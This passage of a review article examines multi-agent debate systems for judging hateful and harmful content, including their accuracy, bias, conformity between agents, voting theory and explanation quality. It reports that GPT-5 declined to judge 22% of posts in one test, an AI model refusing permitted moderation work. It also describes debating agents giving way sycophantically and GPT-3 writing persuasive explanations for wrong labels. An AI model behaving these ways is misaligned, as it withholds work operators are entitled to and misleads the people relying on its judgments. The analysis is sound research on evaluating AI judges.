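| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.1 → 85.0 | 28.7 → 83.0 | 66.3 → 58.2 | 72.2 → 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8 → 83.0 | 52.9 → 73.3 | 74.6 → 78.8 | 77.9 → 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 92.2 → 87.5 | 34.3 → 77.4 | 40.0 → 51.5 | 70.6 → 80.0 |

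*Percentage of posts with the right label, out of "not hateful" and five kinds of hate.*

ARCADE's gain came mostly from normal posts, where single prompts had raised many false alarms, although Sun and colleagues emphasise the improvement on implicit hate. All nine judges they tested improved on normal posts, but only five improved on hard ones and eight got worse on easy ones. In a simpler test with only two labels, ARCADE made GPT-4o more lenient, even though the system includes a prosecutor who presumes guilt. GPT-4o's scores imply that its false positive rate fell from about 35% to 16% and its recall from 94% to 86%.

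On Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, ARCADE had the opposite effect. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy on 1,000 memes rose only from 75.8% to 77.1%. The published figures imply that it caught about 78 more hateful memes and raised about 65 more false alarms.

ARCADE's most practical benefit with GPT-5 may be fewer refusals. GPT-5 declined to judge 22% of the H-VLI posts with a single prompt and 7% with ARCADE, probably because weighing evidence in a trial looks less like producing hate speech. The accuracy figures exclude refused posts. Counting them as errors would lower GPT-5's accuracy to about 63% alone and 81% with ARCADE, a much larger difference than the one in the table.

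#### What the debate contributes

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the system with Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 70.6% |
| Full debate on every post | 74.5% |
| ARCADE, at most one round | 78.0% |
| ARCADE, at most two rounds | 77.7% |
| ARCADE, at most three rounds | 80.0% |
| ARCADE, at most four rounds | 77.8% |

Debating every post added about four points, and sorting the posts first added another five and a half. Of the 1,172 posts sorted, 748 received a single exchange and 250 a longer debate. The system passed the other 174 without any debate, and all of them were harmless. A full debate on an obvious post can evidently make the judgment worse, perhaps because a prosecutor agent that has to keep accusing will eventually find something to object to.

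The number of debate rounds has no clear effect. Three rounds scored about two points higher than one, two or four, but that difference amounts to about 25 posts in a single run, and the debaters' answers include deliberate randomness.

The sorting step can miss hateful slang. One hateful meme in the paper uses "dishwasher" as slang for a woman. The prosecutor agent didn't recognize the term and made no accusation, so the system passed the meme without sending it to a defender or judge.

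Some of ARCADE's gains also come from adding a better model. In the main tests, Qwen3-VL-Plus played the prosecutor and defender, whichever model was the judge. The older Qwen-VL-Plus scored 61.4% alone and 62.0% when it played all the roles, but 70.3% when the newer model played the prosecutor and defender. For this weaker judge, nearly all the improvement came from reading a stronger model's analysis. Sun and colleagues did not test whether one strong model could do as well by writing the case for and against in a single answer, or by voting.

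The dataset may also make the system look better than it is. Language models wrote many of the captions, and the researchers dropped posts on which annotators couldn't reach a majority or disagreed with the caption's intended label. This filtering raised agreement among annotators from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.94. It made the labels more reliable but removed many of the disputed posts that seem to need a trial most.

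### MV-Debate: four ways of reading a post

*MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) assigns each of its four debating agents a way of reading the post rather than a side to defend. A surface analyst looks at explicit words and images, a deep reasoner at implied meanings, a modality contrast agent at conflicts between image and text, and a social contextualist at the cultural background.

A judge scores the four answers. Another agent points out errors in them, and the agents that wrote the two highest-scoring answers revise them. The judge scores the revisions too, and the system keeps them only if the average score rises by at least 0.1. In the next round, every agent reads the best answer so far. The process stops when the agents agree or after three rounds, and then a summary agent gives the verdict.

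The threshold mainly screens out bad revisions. Lu and colleagues present it as a way to avoid unnecessary revision, but the system has to write and score a revision before it can measure the gain. The system does less revision because it revises two answers instead of four.

They tested the system on sarcasm, hateful memes and misinformation, with 500 posts for each. These are the results on hateful memes:

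| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| MV-Debate, Claude Sonnet 4 as all four debaters | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| MV-Debate, four different commercial models | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick alone | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| MV-Debate, Llama 4 Maverick as all four debaters | 74.4 | 76.1 |

The version with four commercial models was the most accurate, but its F1 was slightly below that of GPT-4o alone, which means it caught fewer hateful memes. The scores imply that it found about 117 of them in the sample, compared with about 156 for GPT-4o, and raised far fewer false alarms. A platform that worries more about missed hate than about wrongful removals might prefer GPT-4o alone.

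The result for Llama is hard to attribute to Llama's debating, because even when all four debaters were Llama, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers, OpenAI's o4-mini suggested the revisions and GPT-4o gave the final verdict. The system was slightly less accurate (74.4%) than GPT-4o alone, although its F1 was higher.

The paper's ablations do not say where the gain on hateful memes comes from. Their baseline scores match the results for sarcasm, so they seem to describe that task. There, Llama's accuracy changed as follows:

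| Version | Accuracy on sarcasm |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 75.4% |
| Debate in which agents read all earlier answers | 70.1% |
| Debate without revisions | 80.4% |
| Full system | 82.1% |
| Full system without the modality contrast agent | 75.7% |

When the agents read all the others' answers, as in an ordinary debate, they did worse than a single model. Showing them only the best answer, as selected by a judge, raised accuracy by 12 points. The judge's selection therefore mattered more than the exchange of views, and the judge was a stronger model than the debaters. Claude's accuracy followed the same pattern, at 82.5% alone, 80.4% when it read all the answers and 90.2% in the full system.

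Revision raised Llama's score by 1.7 points, or about nine posts, and Claude's by 5.1. Removing the modality contrast agent lowered Llama's score by 6.4 points, while removing the surface analyst lowered it by only 1.7. The larger drop makes sense for sarcasm, which often depends on a caption that contradicts its image. The same may be true of hateful memes, but Lu and colleagues did not report that test.

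### A moderator that can ask for advice

Debating every post takes a lot of computation, and many moderators would more naturally ask someone who knows the subject. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that works this way. A moderator agent is given the post and the group it concerns, and answers "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure". It can also request a consultation. If it does, software searches Wikipedia for background on the group and uses the text to build a "community agent". The moderator agent reads the community agent's opinion and then makes the final decision.

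Background information could help in judging a post that calls for America to return to "how things were in the South before." The post contains no insult, but an article on slavery or the Jim Crow segregation laws makes its meaning plain.

The researchers tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 posts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. Most of the dataset's toxic examples contain no open insult. The researchers compared the system with a plain prompt, a prompt with a few labelled examples, and chain of thought. They also ran the moderator without its adviser.

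| Target of the post | Plain prompt | Examples | Chain of thought | With adviser | Moderator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 64 |
| Asian people | 22 | 40 | 54 | 68 | 39 |
| Jewish people | 35 | 50 | 46 | 75 | 47 |
| Muslims | 33 | 52 | 56 | 79 | 33 |
| Women | 45 | 43 | 59 | 71 | 28 |
| LGBTQ people | 43 | 41 | 59 | 77 | 0 |
| Average | 42 | 51 | 59 | 75 | 35 |

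*Recall in per cent.*

The published rates imply that about 285 of the 600 posts were hateful. The system with the adviser found about 213 of them, and chain of thought found about 167. The system's false positive rate was about 3%, slightly lower than that of chain of thought, so it didn't find more hateful posts by flagging everything. Each group had only 40 to 52 hateful posts, so the ranking within a group is uncertain. On posts about Black people, for instance, chain of thought found one more hateful post than the system with the adviser. But the system's overall lead of about 46 posts is too large to be explained by a few chance results.

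#### The role, the facts or the second opinion

Gajewska and colleagues attribute the system's performance to the consultation, because recall fell from 75% to 35% without it. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The moderator alone did worse than a plain prompt to the same model, and it flagged no posts about LGBTQ people. A moderator set up to work with an adviser may leave difficult posts as "unsure". If the researchers counted "unsure" as harmless, which the paper doesn't specify, the ablation would mostly measure how often the moderator gave that answer. The system's 16-point lead over chain of thought is a better estimate of what it adds.

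Even that lead has several possible causes. Removing the community agent takes away its role as a member of the group, the facts from Wikipedia and the second reading of the post all at once. The system also receives the target group as an input, which gives it an extra clue if the other prompts did not name the group. A real platform would have to identify the group first, and an error would lead the moderator to consult the wrong community agent.

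In the persona experiment by the same three researchers and a colleague, personas helped Gemini only when they came with background information from Wikipedia. The information may therefore matter more than the identity of the agent that presents it.

A direct test would give the moderator the Wikipedia text without a community agent, then a community agent without the text, then a neutral second reader with neither. If the text alone produced most of the gain, an operator could put the text in the prompt and drop the community agent.

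The system also relies on the moderator to request advice when it needs it. The system misclassified one hateful post saying that most people who clean up after films are Asian, and another asking why women were still fighting when they already had the vote. Both sound factual, so a moderator could be confident in the wrong judgment and never request advice. The paper doesn't report how often the moderator consulted the community agent, so both this risk and the system's running cost are unclear.

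### Whose standard applies

In PREDICT, the pun on President Moon's name has the dataset label "hateful". ARCADE's definition of hate speech excludes attacks based on political affiliation or policy, so a judge that applied it perfectly would probably not flag the pun. More debate between agents can't resolve this difference, because someone has to choose the definition first.

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, propose letting individual users decide. Their system, PRISM, keeps a profile of each user with separate thresholds for ten features of a comment, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A manager agent reads the comment and the profile, then calls on up to three experts: a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. If the experts disagree, the manager can add a "ghost" agent that judges as the user would. A final agent combines their opinions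 and decides whether to hide the comment.

The profile changes as the user flags comments. For each feature on which a flagged comment scores below the user's threshold, the new threshold is

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × score

where α falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as the user rates more comments. Suppose α is 0.2, the threshold for insults is 0.5, and the user flags a comment that scores 0.3. The threshold drops to 0.46, so the system will hide slightly milder insults in future.

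This rule can lower the wrong threshold when a user flags a comment. If the user objects to a violent comment that scores 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for insult, the violence threshold doesn't change because the score is already above it. The insult threshold drops to 0.42, even though the user didn't object to insults. Comments that the user leaves alone can raise thresholds again, but a few flags could still make the filter stricter about content the user didn't object to.

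PRISM was tested with GPT-4.1-mini on 1,702 judgments by 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and was scored against each annotator's own labels instead of the majority's.

| Filter | Average F1 of the two labels |
|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | 61.8 |
| User's profile, single agent | 74.5 |
| User's profile, several agents | 81.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from the profile and the rest from dividing the work among agents. The full system found 750 of the 752 comments that users considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 that they considered acceptable. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that seeing hate harms users more than missing some harmless comments. This balance is also a choice of standard, and the system sets it for the user.

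The scores may also be too high, because PRISM may have built the profiles partly from the same judgments it had to predict. The main test has about 17 judgments per annotator, and the selected annotators had made only 10 to 25 in total. The researchers describe holding judgments back only for a separate experiment on how fast profiles improve. That experiment does support the basic idea, since profiles based on as few as two judgments already beat the common standard.

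Personal filters could also shift the work of moderation from the platform to the people hate speech targets. To avoid this, Gajewska and colleagues suggest that the platform keep enforcing a baseline against severe abuse and use personal profiles only for borderline posts. Users could also subscribe to a profile maintained by a civil society group, so they wouldn't have to read and flag abuse to train their own. Neither arrangement was part of the experiment. A personal filter hides a post from only one reader, so the platform still needs a common rule for what to remove for everyone.

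For those decisions, agents could identify disputed posts and leave the verdict to people. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents separately judge 1,000 comments from the same corpus, each with a different priority: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. At least two agents dissented on 762 comments, too many to send to moderators, so the researchers also measured how similar the agents' written reasons were. Human annotators disagreed most about the 127 comments on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts.

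One of these comments accused an unnamed group of "destroying everything we built". The agents identified the same degrading language and political context. Those focused on harm and community norms argued for removing the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law argued for keeping it.

The system identified the most disputed quarter of comments with an F1 of 0.59 when it used the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts, compared with 0.50 when it used only how evenly the votes split. Escalating every comment would score 0.40, so the method helps but is far from precise. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so it depends on giving them different priorities. Wawer and Chudziak caution that people may disagree because a comment lacks context, not because their values differ, and that the method can't tell these cases apart. They have not yet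 tested it with professional moderators.

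## Tests of bias and conformity in debating judges

An accuracy score doesn't show whether debate has made a judge easier to sway. The verdict on a post should not depend on which debater speaks first, how much padding the text contains or what the prompt claims most people think. Researchers have tested debating judges for this kind of bias and for conformity, the tendency of agents to give way to one another. Most used general questions rather than harmful content, so the results apply to moderation only indirectly.

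### Altering what should not matter

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had a judge compare two answers to the same question. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher score won. A critic then pointed out weaknesses in the judgment and gave its own scores, and the judge kept or revised its verdict. This continued for three rounds. The critic was instructed to criticize rigorously and encouraged to disagree.

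The researchers ran each comparison with an ordinary prompt and again with an altered one that every agent saw. They tested four alterations:

- Order: the two answers swap places.
- Length: a longer version replaces the second answer, with little real improvement in quality.
- Claimed majority: the prompt states that most people prefer one of the answers.
- Added reasoning: the agents must work through the question before assessing the answers.

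The consistency rate is the share of comparisons in which both prompts lead to the same verdict. The rates here are for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, on 480 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding.

| Critic | Order | Length | Claimed majority | Added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before debate) | 0.772 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
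| Copy of the judge, one round | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.723 |
| Copy of the judge, three rounds | 0.702 | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one round | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one round | 0.621 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one round | 0.594 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-V3, three rounds | 0.617 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.646 |

Swapping the answers changed about 110 of the 480 verdicts before debate, about 145 after one round with a copy of the judge, and about 195 after one round with DeepSeek-V3. The increase was much smaller with Llama as the critic.

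The researchers tested nine judge-critic pairs on two datasets. The first round of debate lowered consistency in all 72 comparisons, by 8 percentage points on average. The drop was largest for added reasoning (11 points) and smallest for a claimed majority (4 points). Later rounds restored little of the lost consistency. On HAJailBench, the first round also had the largest effect, but it improved agreement with human labels. That agreement fell only slightly after the third round.

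### What a changed verdict shows

Some of the drop that Ma and colleagues interpret as increased bias may be ordinary instability. A debate produces several long texts before the verdict, so a small early difference can grow. If one score moves by a point, a narrow win can become a tie, which counts as a changed verdict. The researchers set the randomness in the models' wording close to zero, but they did not report how often repeating a debate with the same prompt changed the verdict.

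The consistency rate also does not measure the direction of a change. In the length test, a switch to the shorter answer lowers the rate as much as a switch to the longer one. A change of verdict after added reasoning is even harder to interpret as bias, because people use chain of thought to correct wrong verdicts.

Consistency is not accuracy either. A moderator that labelled every post "unsafe" would be perfectly consistent. Inconsistency does limit accuracy, though. If swapping the answers changes which one wins, at most one of the two verdicts can be right. When a share *c* of verdicts stays the same, average accuracy over the two orders can therefore be no higher than

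(1 + c) / 2

For the judge in the table, this limit is 88.6% before debate and 79.7% after one round with DeepSeek-V3. The judge's actual accuracy could be well below both limits, so debate might still have improved it. Human preference labels in the second dataset could have shown whether it did, but the published results for that dataset are also consistency rates.

One experiment suggests that instability isn't the whole explanation. The researchers applied PINE to an older Qwen model and used that model as the critic. PINE changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. GPT-4o-mini's consistency as a judge when the answers were swapped fell from 0.793 before debate to 0.667 after one round with a copy of itself. With the PINE critic, it was 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three.

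The PINE critic did not lower consistency, which suggests that extra text alone does not make verdicts unstable. The critic's insensitivity to order seems to have carried over to the judge, just as other critics' biases may have carried over to their judges. Operators should therefore test the critic for bias as carefully as the judge.

### Reading independent judgments instead

Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads several judgments written independently by other models and either selects the best one or writes its own verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge reading four judgments, consistency under swapped answers was 0.823 when it selected a judgment and 0.819 when it wrote its own. Both were slightly above the 0.793 GPT-4o-mini scored alone and far above the 0.667 it scored when it debated a copy of itself.

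Across all the tests, meta-judges were 1.4 points less consistent than single judges. Most of that loss came from meta-judges that read two judgments. With three or four, there was no significant difference overall. Claims about the majority still lowered meta-judges' consistency by an average of 2.6 points compared with a single judge. This makes sense because every judgment came from a model that had read the same claim.

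Adding the PINE model to the pool hardly helped. Meta-judges selected its judgments less often than chance, perhaps because an older model writes less convincing explanations. The meta-judges evidently didn't recognise which judgment was free of order bias.

In JailJudge's last stage, an inference agent reads a judgment and several votes on it, much like a meta-judge. The procedure tested on HAJailBench is closer to a debate, but its final judge gives no score until the critic and defender have finished. The judge therefore has no earlier verdict to abandon, so the losses that Ma and colleagues measured may not fully apply.

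### Agents that give way to one another

A model is sycophantic when it agrees too readily, usually with its user. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied this behaviour between debating agents, using five-round debates on multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro, which covers academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA.

The main measure, the "disagreement collapse rate", covers questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. It is the share of these questions on which the agents fail to reach a unanimous correct answer or, if the system has a judge, the judge picks a wrong answer. For two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86%. The pair's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for one copy alone. Adding a judge lowered the collapse rate to 41% and raised accuracy to 85.3%.

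The name of this measure is misleading, because a debate also counts as collapsed if both agents keep their original answers. The 86% therefore includes debates in which neither agent gave in. To measure giving in more directly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini score each agent's sycophancy from the transcript. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). But part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that change their answers to match others.

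Yao and colleagues then gave the agents personas on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but all their combinations scored between 82.0% and 83.9%. A mixed pair of Qwen and Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1% and did best when both were troublemakers, which doesn't fit the paper's advice to combine the two personas. No combination in either pair reached the 85.5% that a single Qwen model scored. Changing the judge's persona made little difference.

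On MMLU Pro, accuracy was 66.6% with two Qwen agents and 72.1% with three. The improvement may come from voting, since two agents in a group of three can outvote a mistaken third. The experiment did not test voting without debate.

#### How conformity varies

Conformity also depends on the model and on who speaks first. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports on debates about moral dilemmas, which resemble disputed moderation cases because people disagree about the right answer. When models spoke in turn, verdicts already given in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of giving the same verdict by about nine and Gemini's by about five, but had almost no effect on Claude's. Having all agents answer at the same time removes this influence within a round.

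Newer models may have the opposite problem. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Models prompted to be friendly reported strong agreement with the other model in 71–96% of their replies, compared with 10–19% for models prompted to be hostile. Yet a model's final choice was the same as its first in 92–97% of comparisons.

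This matters for PREDICT, the debate between Korean rule books, in which the judge takes a concession as a sign that one side's case is weak. Qian's results suggest that a concession may partly reflect the tone of the prompt. But these opinion questions had no correct answers, so it could be sensible for a model to keep its answer. A model might change its answer more readily if an opponent pointed out a clear mistake.

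### Winning, agreeing or adding evidence

The instructions to the debaters may matter more than the number of rounds. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned answer before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, agents revise their answers until they agree. In collaborative debate, agents add missing evidence, look for weaknesses in their own claims and accept each other's correct points. In this format, software checks that the agents' quotations are exact.

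The main task was to decide whether a reply by GPT-4 contained a mistake, a yes-or-no verdict like many safety judgments. The scores below are F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall than to precision.

| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two models alone | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Vote | 81.5 | 79.2 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 24.9 |
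| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 82.1 |

Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence, while consensus-seeking agents tended to repeat each other. Collaborative debate scored highest of the three debate formats for both pairs of models, but the pair that included DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. When the two models were about equally good, collaborative debate beat the stronger one alone by 2.1 to 2.6 points in ten repeated runs. Self-consistency scored lower than collaborative debate with the same number of tokens.

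Chen and colleagues explain the results with game theory. A competitive debater benefits from persuading the judge whether or not its answer is right, so in the worst case the judge learns nothing about the truth from its messages. Consensus-seeking agents discard disagreements that could have corrected the verdict. The researchers prove that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive or consensus-seeking debate, but the proof compares the worst outcome of competitive debate with the best outcomes of the other two. That choice partly determines the ranking, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

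Competition between debaters can help, as it did on HAJailBench, where debate between a critic and a defender on opposite sides considerably improved Qwen's verdicts. PREDICT and ARCADE, two of the systems for judging hateful posts, make their debates less competitive by allowing concessions.

### Two theories of debate and voting

Two proofs reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether debate beats an independent vote. They differ mainly in what they assume an agent learns from another agent's reply.

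#### Counting answers

*Debate or Vote* models debate between agents that learn only how many agents gave each answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 for the correct label and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct label is 3/5, or 60%. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to a label's weight for every agent that gave it. If three answers are correct, its weights become 6 and 4, and its belief stays at 60%. If four are correct, its belief rises to 70%, and if two are correct, it falls to 50%. On average three are correct, so the expected belief doesn't change.

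The proof assumes that an agent's peers, on average, assign the correct answer the same probability as the agent does. This is true at the start of a debate if the agents are identical and all read one another's answers. Voting becomes more reliable as the number of agents grows, provided that their answers are independent and the correct answer is the most likely one.

#### Weighing reasons

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, assume that agents learn from the content of a reply. Each agent considers several interpretations of the task, which the researchers call latent concepts. It asks how likely each reply would be under each interpretation, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their proof that debate beats a majority vote on the initial answers rests on these main assumptions:

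- One interpretation is correct, and it makes a correct answer more likely than any other interpretation does.
- The task itself is more likely under the correct interpretation.
- No agent rules out any interpretation from the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' replies are independent, and depend only on that interpretation and the agent itself.
- At least one initial reply fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

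In the earlier example of a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, suppose four agents answer "unsafe" because the slur appears, and a fifth cites the policy's exception for condemnation. A majority vote returns "unsafe", and an agent that only counts answers also moves towards "unsafe".

Suppose an agent weighs the replies as Hu and colleagues assume, and begins undecided on whether the exception applies. Each of the four "unsafe" replies is only 1.2 times as likely if the exception doesn't apply, because an agent could easily have overlooked it. The fifth reply is 10 times as likely if the exception does apply. Together, the replies make the odds that the exception applies 10 / 1.2⁴, or about 4.8 to 1. The agent's belief that the post is safe rises from 50% to about 83%, even though four of the five replies called it unsafe.

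The theories disagree about whether a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one. An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that this matters. When they prevented agents from abandoning a correct answer, five rounds of debate reached an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote and about 71% for ordinary debate. But this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, reached 76.3% at best, slightly below the vote.

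Neither model fully describes real agents. Counting answers ignores the reasons agents give. Copies of one model are also hardly independent, because they often share the same misreading and, after the first round, have read each other's replies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases. They also note that their first assumption may hold less well on ambiguous tasks, which include many moderation disputes.

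#### What the experiments show

Hu and colleagues compared debate among seven judges with a vote across 22 combinations of model and dataset. Debate scored higher in 15, lower in six and the same in one, but most of the differences were within the margins of error. Debate improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on all six datasets, for example from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests how well models compare answers. The small Qwen models gained on only two of six. The largest difference was for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 74.0% on a reasoning test with debate and 81.8% with the vote. Debate ran for up to ten rounds, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

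*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, and reports that no debate beat its strongest member working alone. Voting hardly helped either, since the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Shared errors limit both methods. According to the variance formula in *SLMJury*, *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only

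K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.75. Adding more copies can't raise the figure above 2.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found a similar limit when three copies of a model judged whether evidence supported a claim. On six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below, though the single judge was a different version of the model. Second-round arguments added little new. Much of the difference came from the panel correctly identifying more of one class and fewer of the other, as chain of thought often did in the tests of hate speech and profanity.

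A panel can also vote after reading a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised the accuracy of voting panels from 43.1% to 62.5%, the largest gain among the simple ways of combining several judges. This result concerns judges who read a debate between others, not agents that revise their own answers.

### When to stop a debate

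Most systems in this field stop after a set number of rounds or when all agents agree. Hu and colleagues designed a rule that stops once the group's performance has settled:

1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. Fit a curve to those counts. It combines two beta-binomial distributions, so it can have one peak for questions that most judges get right and another for those that most get wrong.
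3. Find the largest gap between the cumulative form of this curve and that of the previous round, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Stop when the gap has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) bases its rule for stopping debates on Wald's sequential test, a classical method for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to stop collecting more. The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten rounds. But it needs the correct answers to a whole set of questions, so a moderator can't apply it to a new post. An operator could use it on labelled posts to choose a number of rounds in advance. Another option might be to track how many judges vote "unsafe", which requires no labels, but the paper doesn't test that version.

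A stable result may still be wrong. By the second round on JudgeBench, another test in which judges compare answers, Hu and colleagues' judges were usually either all right or all wrong. Counting how many judges agree then gives little indication of how reliable the verdict is. Similarly, reasoning pushed guard models' scores towards 0 or 1, even when the models were wrong.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) likewise reports that one round of debate erases the disagreement that could show which answers need checking. This would be a problem for a system like the one Wawer and Chudziak propose, which sends disputed posts to people. Their agents judge separately, which preserves the disagreement. A system that uses debate should record each agent's vote before the agents read one another's answers.

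### How much applies to moderation

Little of this evidence comes from judging harmful content.

| Work | Material | Relevance to safety judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Pairs of answers to general questions | Up to 44 of 439 items in the second dataset may contain explicit material, but they have no separate results |
| Yao and colleagues | Academic and common-sense questions | No safety data |
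| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning, truthfulness and comparisons of answers | No moderation data |
| Choi and colleagues | Seven tests, one on preferences for helpful and harmless replies | The preference test compares two replies and doesn't ask whether one breaks a policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Finding mistakes, mathematics and harmful requests | The harmful requests test what the models write, not how they judge |
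| Qian | Political and social opinions | Disputed values, but no correct labels |

Chen and colleagues found that collaborative debate kept attack success on the harmful requests below 0.3%, compared with 20–23% for consensus-seeking debate. This suggests that the form of a debate can affect how safely models answer, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still be a poor judge of other people's posts.

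The most direct evidence of bias in safety judges comes from a study without debate. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models that compared the safety of different sources of text. Apologetic wording alone could shift the models' preferences by up to 98%, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Combining the verdicts of several models improved resistance and agreement with people, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to such wording. In a debate, a polite refusal at the start of a harmful reply could therefore plausibly mislead a critic, which could pass the error on to the judge, but none of these experiments tested that.

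Ma and colleagues' alterations also need adapting, because a moderator usually judges one post and has no second answer to swap. An operator could instead change the order of the critic and defender, pad a chatbot's reply with disclaimers, or add a false statement that most users had reported the post. Rerunning each unaltered debate would show how much of the difference in verdicts was ordinary instability. These tests need no human labels, so an operator could run them on current traffic, but would still need labels to check whether the more consistent procedure is also more accurate.

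## Whether the explanations are accurate and useful

A judge model can give the right label with a poor explanation, or the wrong label with a convincing one. An explanation can meet any of three standards without meeting the others:

- Persuasive: readers accept it.
- Faithful: it states what actually produced the verdict.
- Useful: it helps a moderator or user reach the correct decision.

An operator who wants to know why a judge repeatedly misclassifies a certain kind of post needs faithful explanations. A moderator with 20 seconds per post mostly needs useful ones. A persuasive explanation helps only when the verdict is right. Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful if it points to something real in the post.

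Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, prompted GPT-3 to explain why a tweet was hateful. The tweet, labeled "non-hateful" in its dataset, told the writer's critics to ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3's explanation was that the tweet played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who read the tweet without the explanation rated it non-hateful, while two of the three others who read it with the explanation rated it hateful.

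The explanation seems to have persuaded its readers, though three are too few to be sure. It was unfaithful because the verdict came from the prompt, and it wasn't useful because the verdict was wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why the tweet was harmless, it did so just as readily, and all three readers of that version agreed.

### The GPT-3 study

Wang and colleagues used 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post and highlighted the words that justified any "hateful" or "offensive" label. The annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. GPT-3 wrote an argument for each label, directly or step by step, so half of the arguments supported the wrong label. Another prompt asked only for the tweet's context. The researchers then recruited 2,400 people in the United States, and three of them rated each combination of tweet and explanation.

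Readers generally found the explanations fluent but somewhat less persuasive. On harmless tweets, they rated the direct argument for the wrong label, "hateful", as more persuasive on average (3.37 out of 5) than the direct argument for the right label, "non-hateful" (3.03), perhaps because many of these tweets contained slurs.

| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
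| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| "Hateful", direct | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| "Non-hateful", direct | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| "Hateful", step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| "Non-hateful", step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both sides, direct | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both sides, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

*Average hatefulness from 1 to 5, as rated by readers.*

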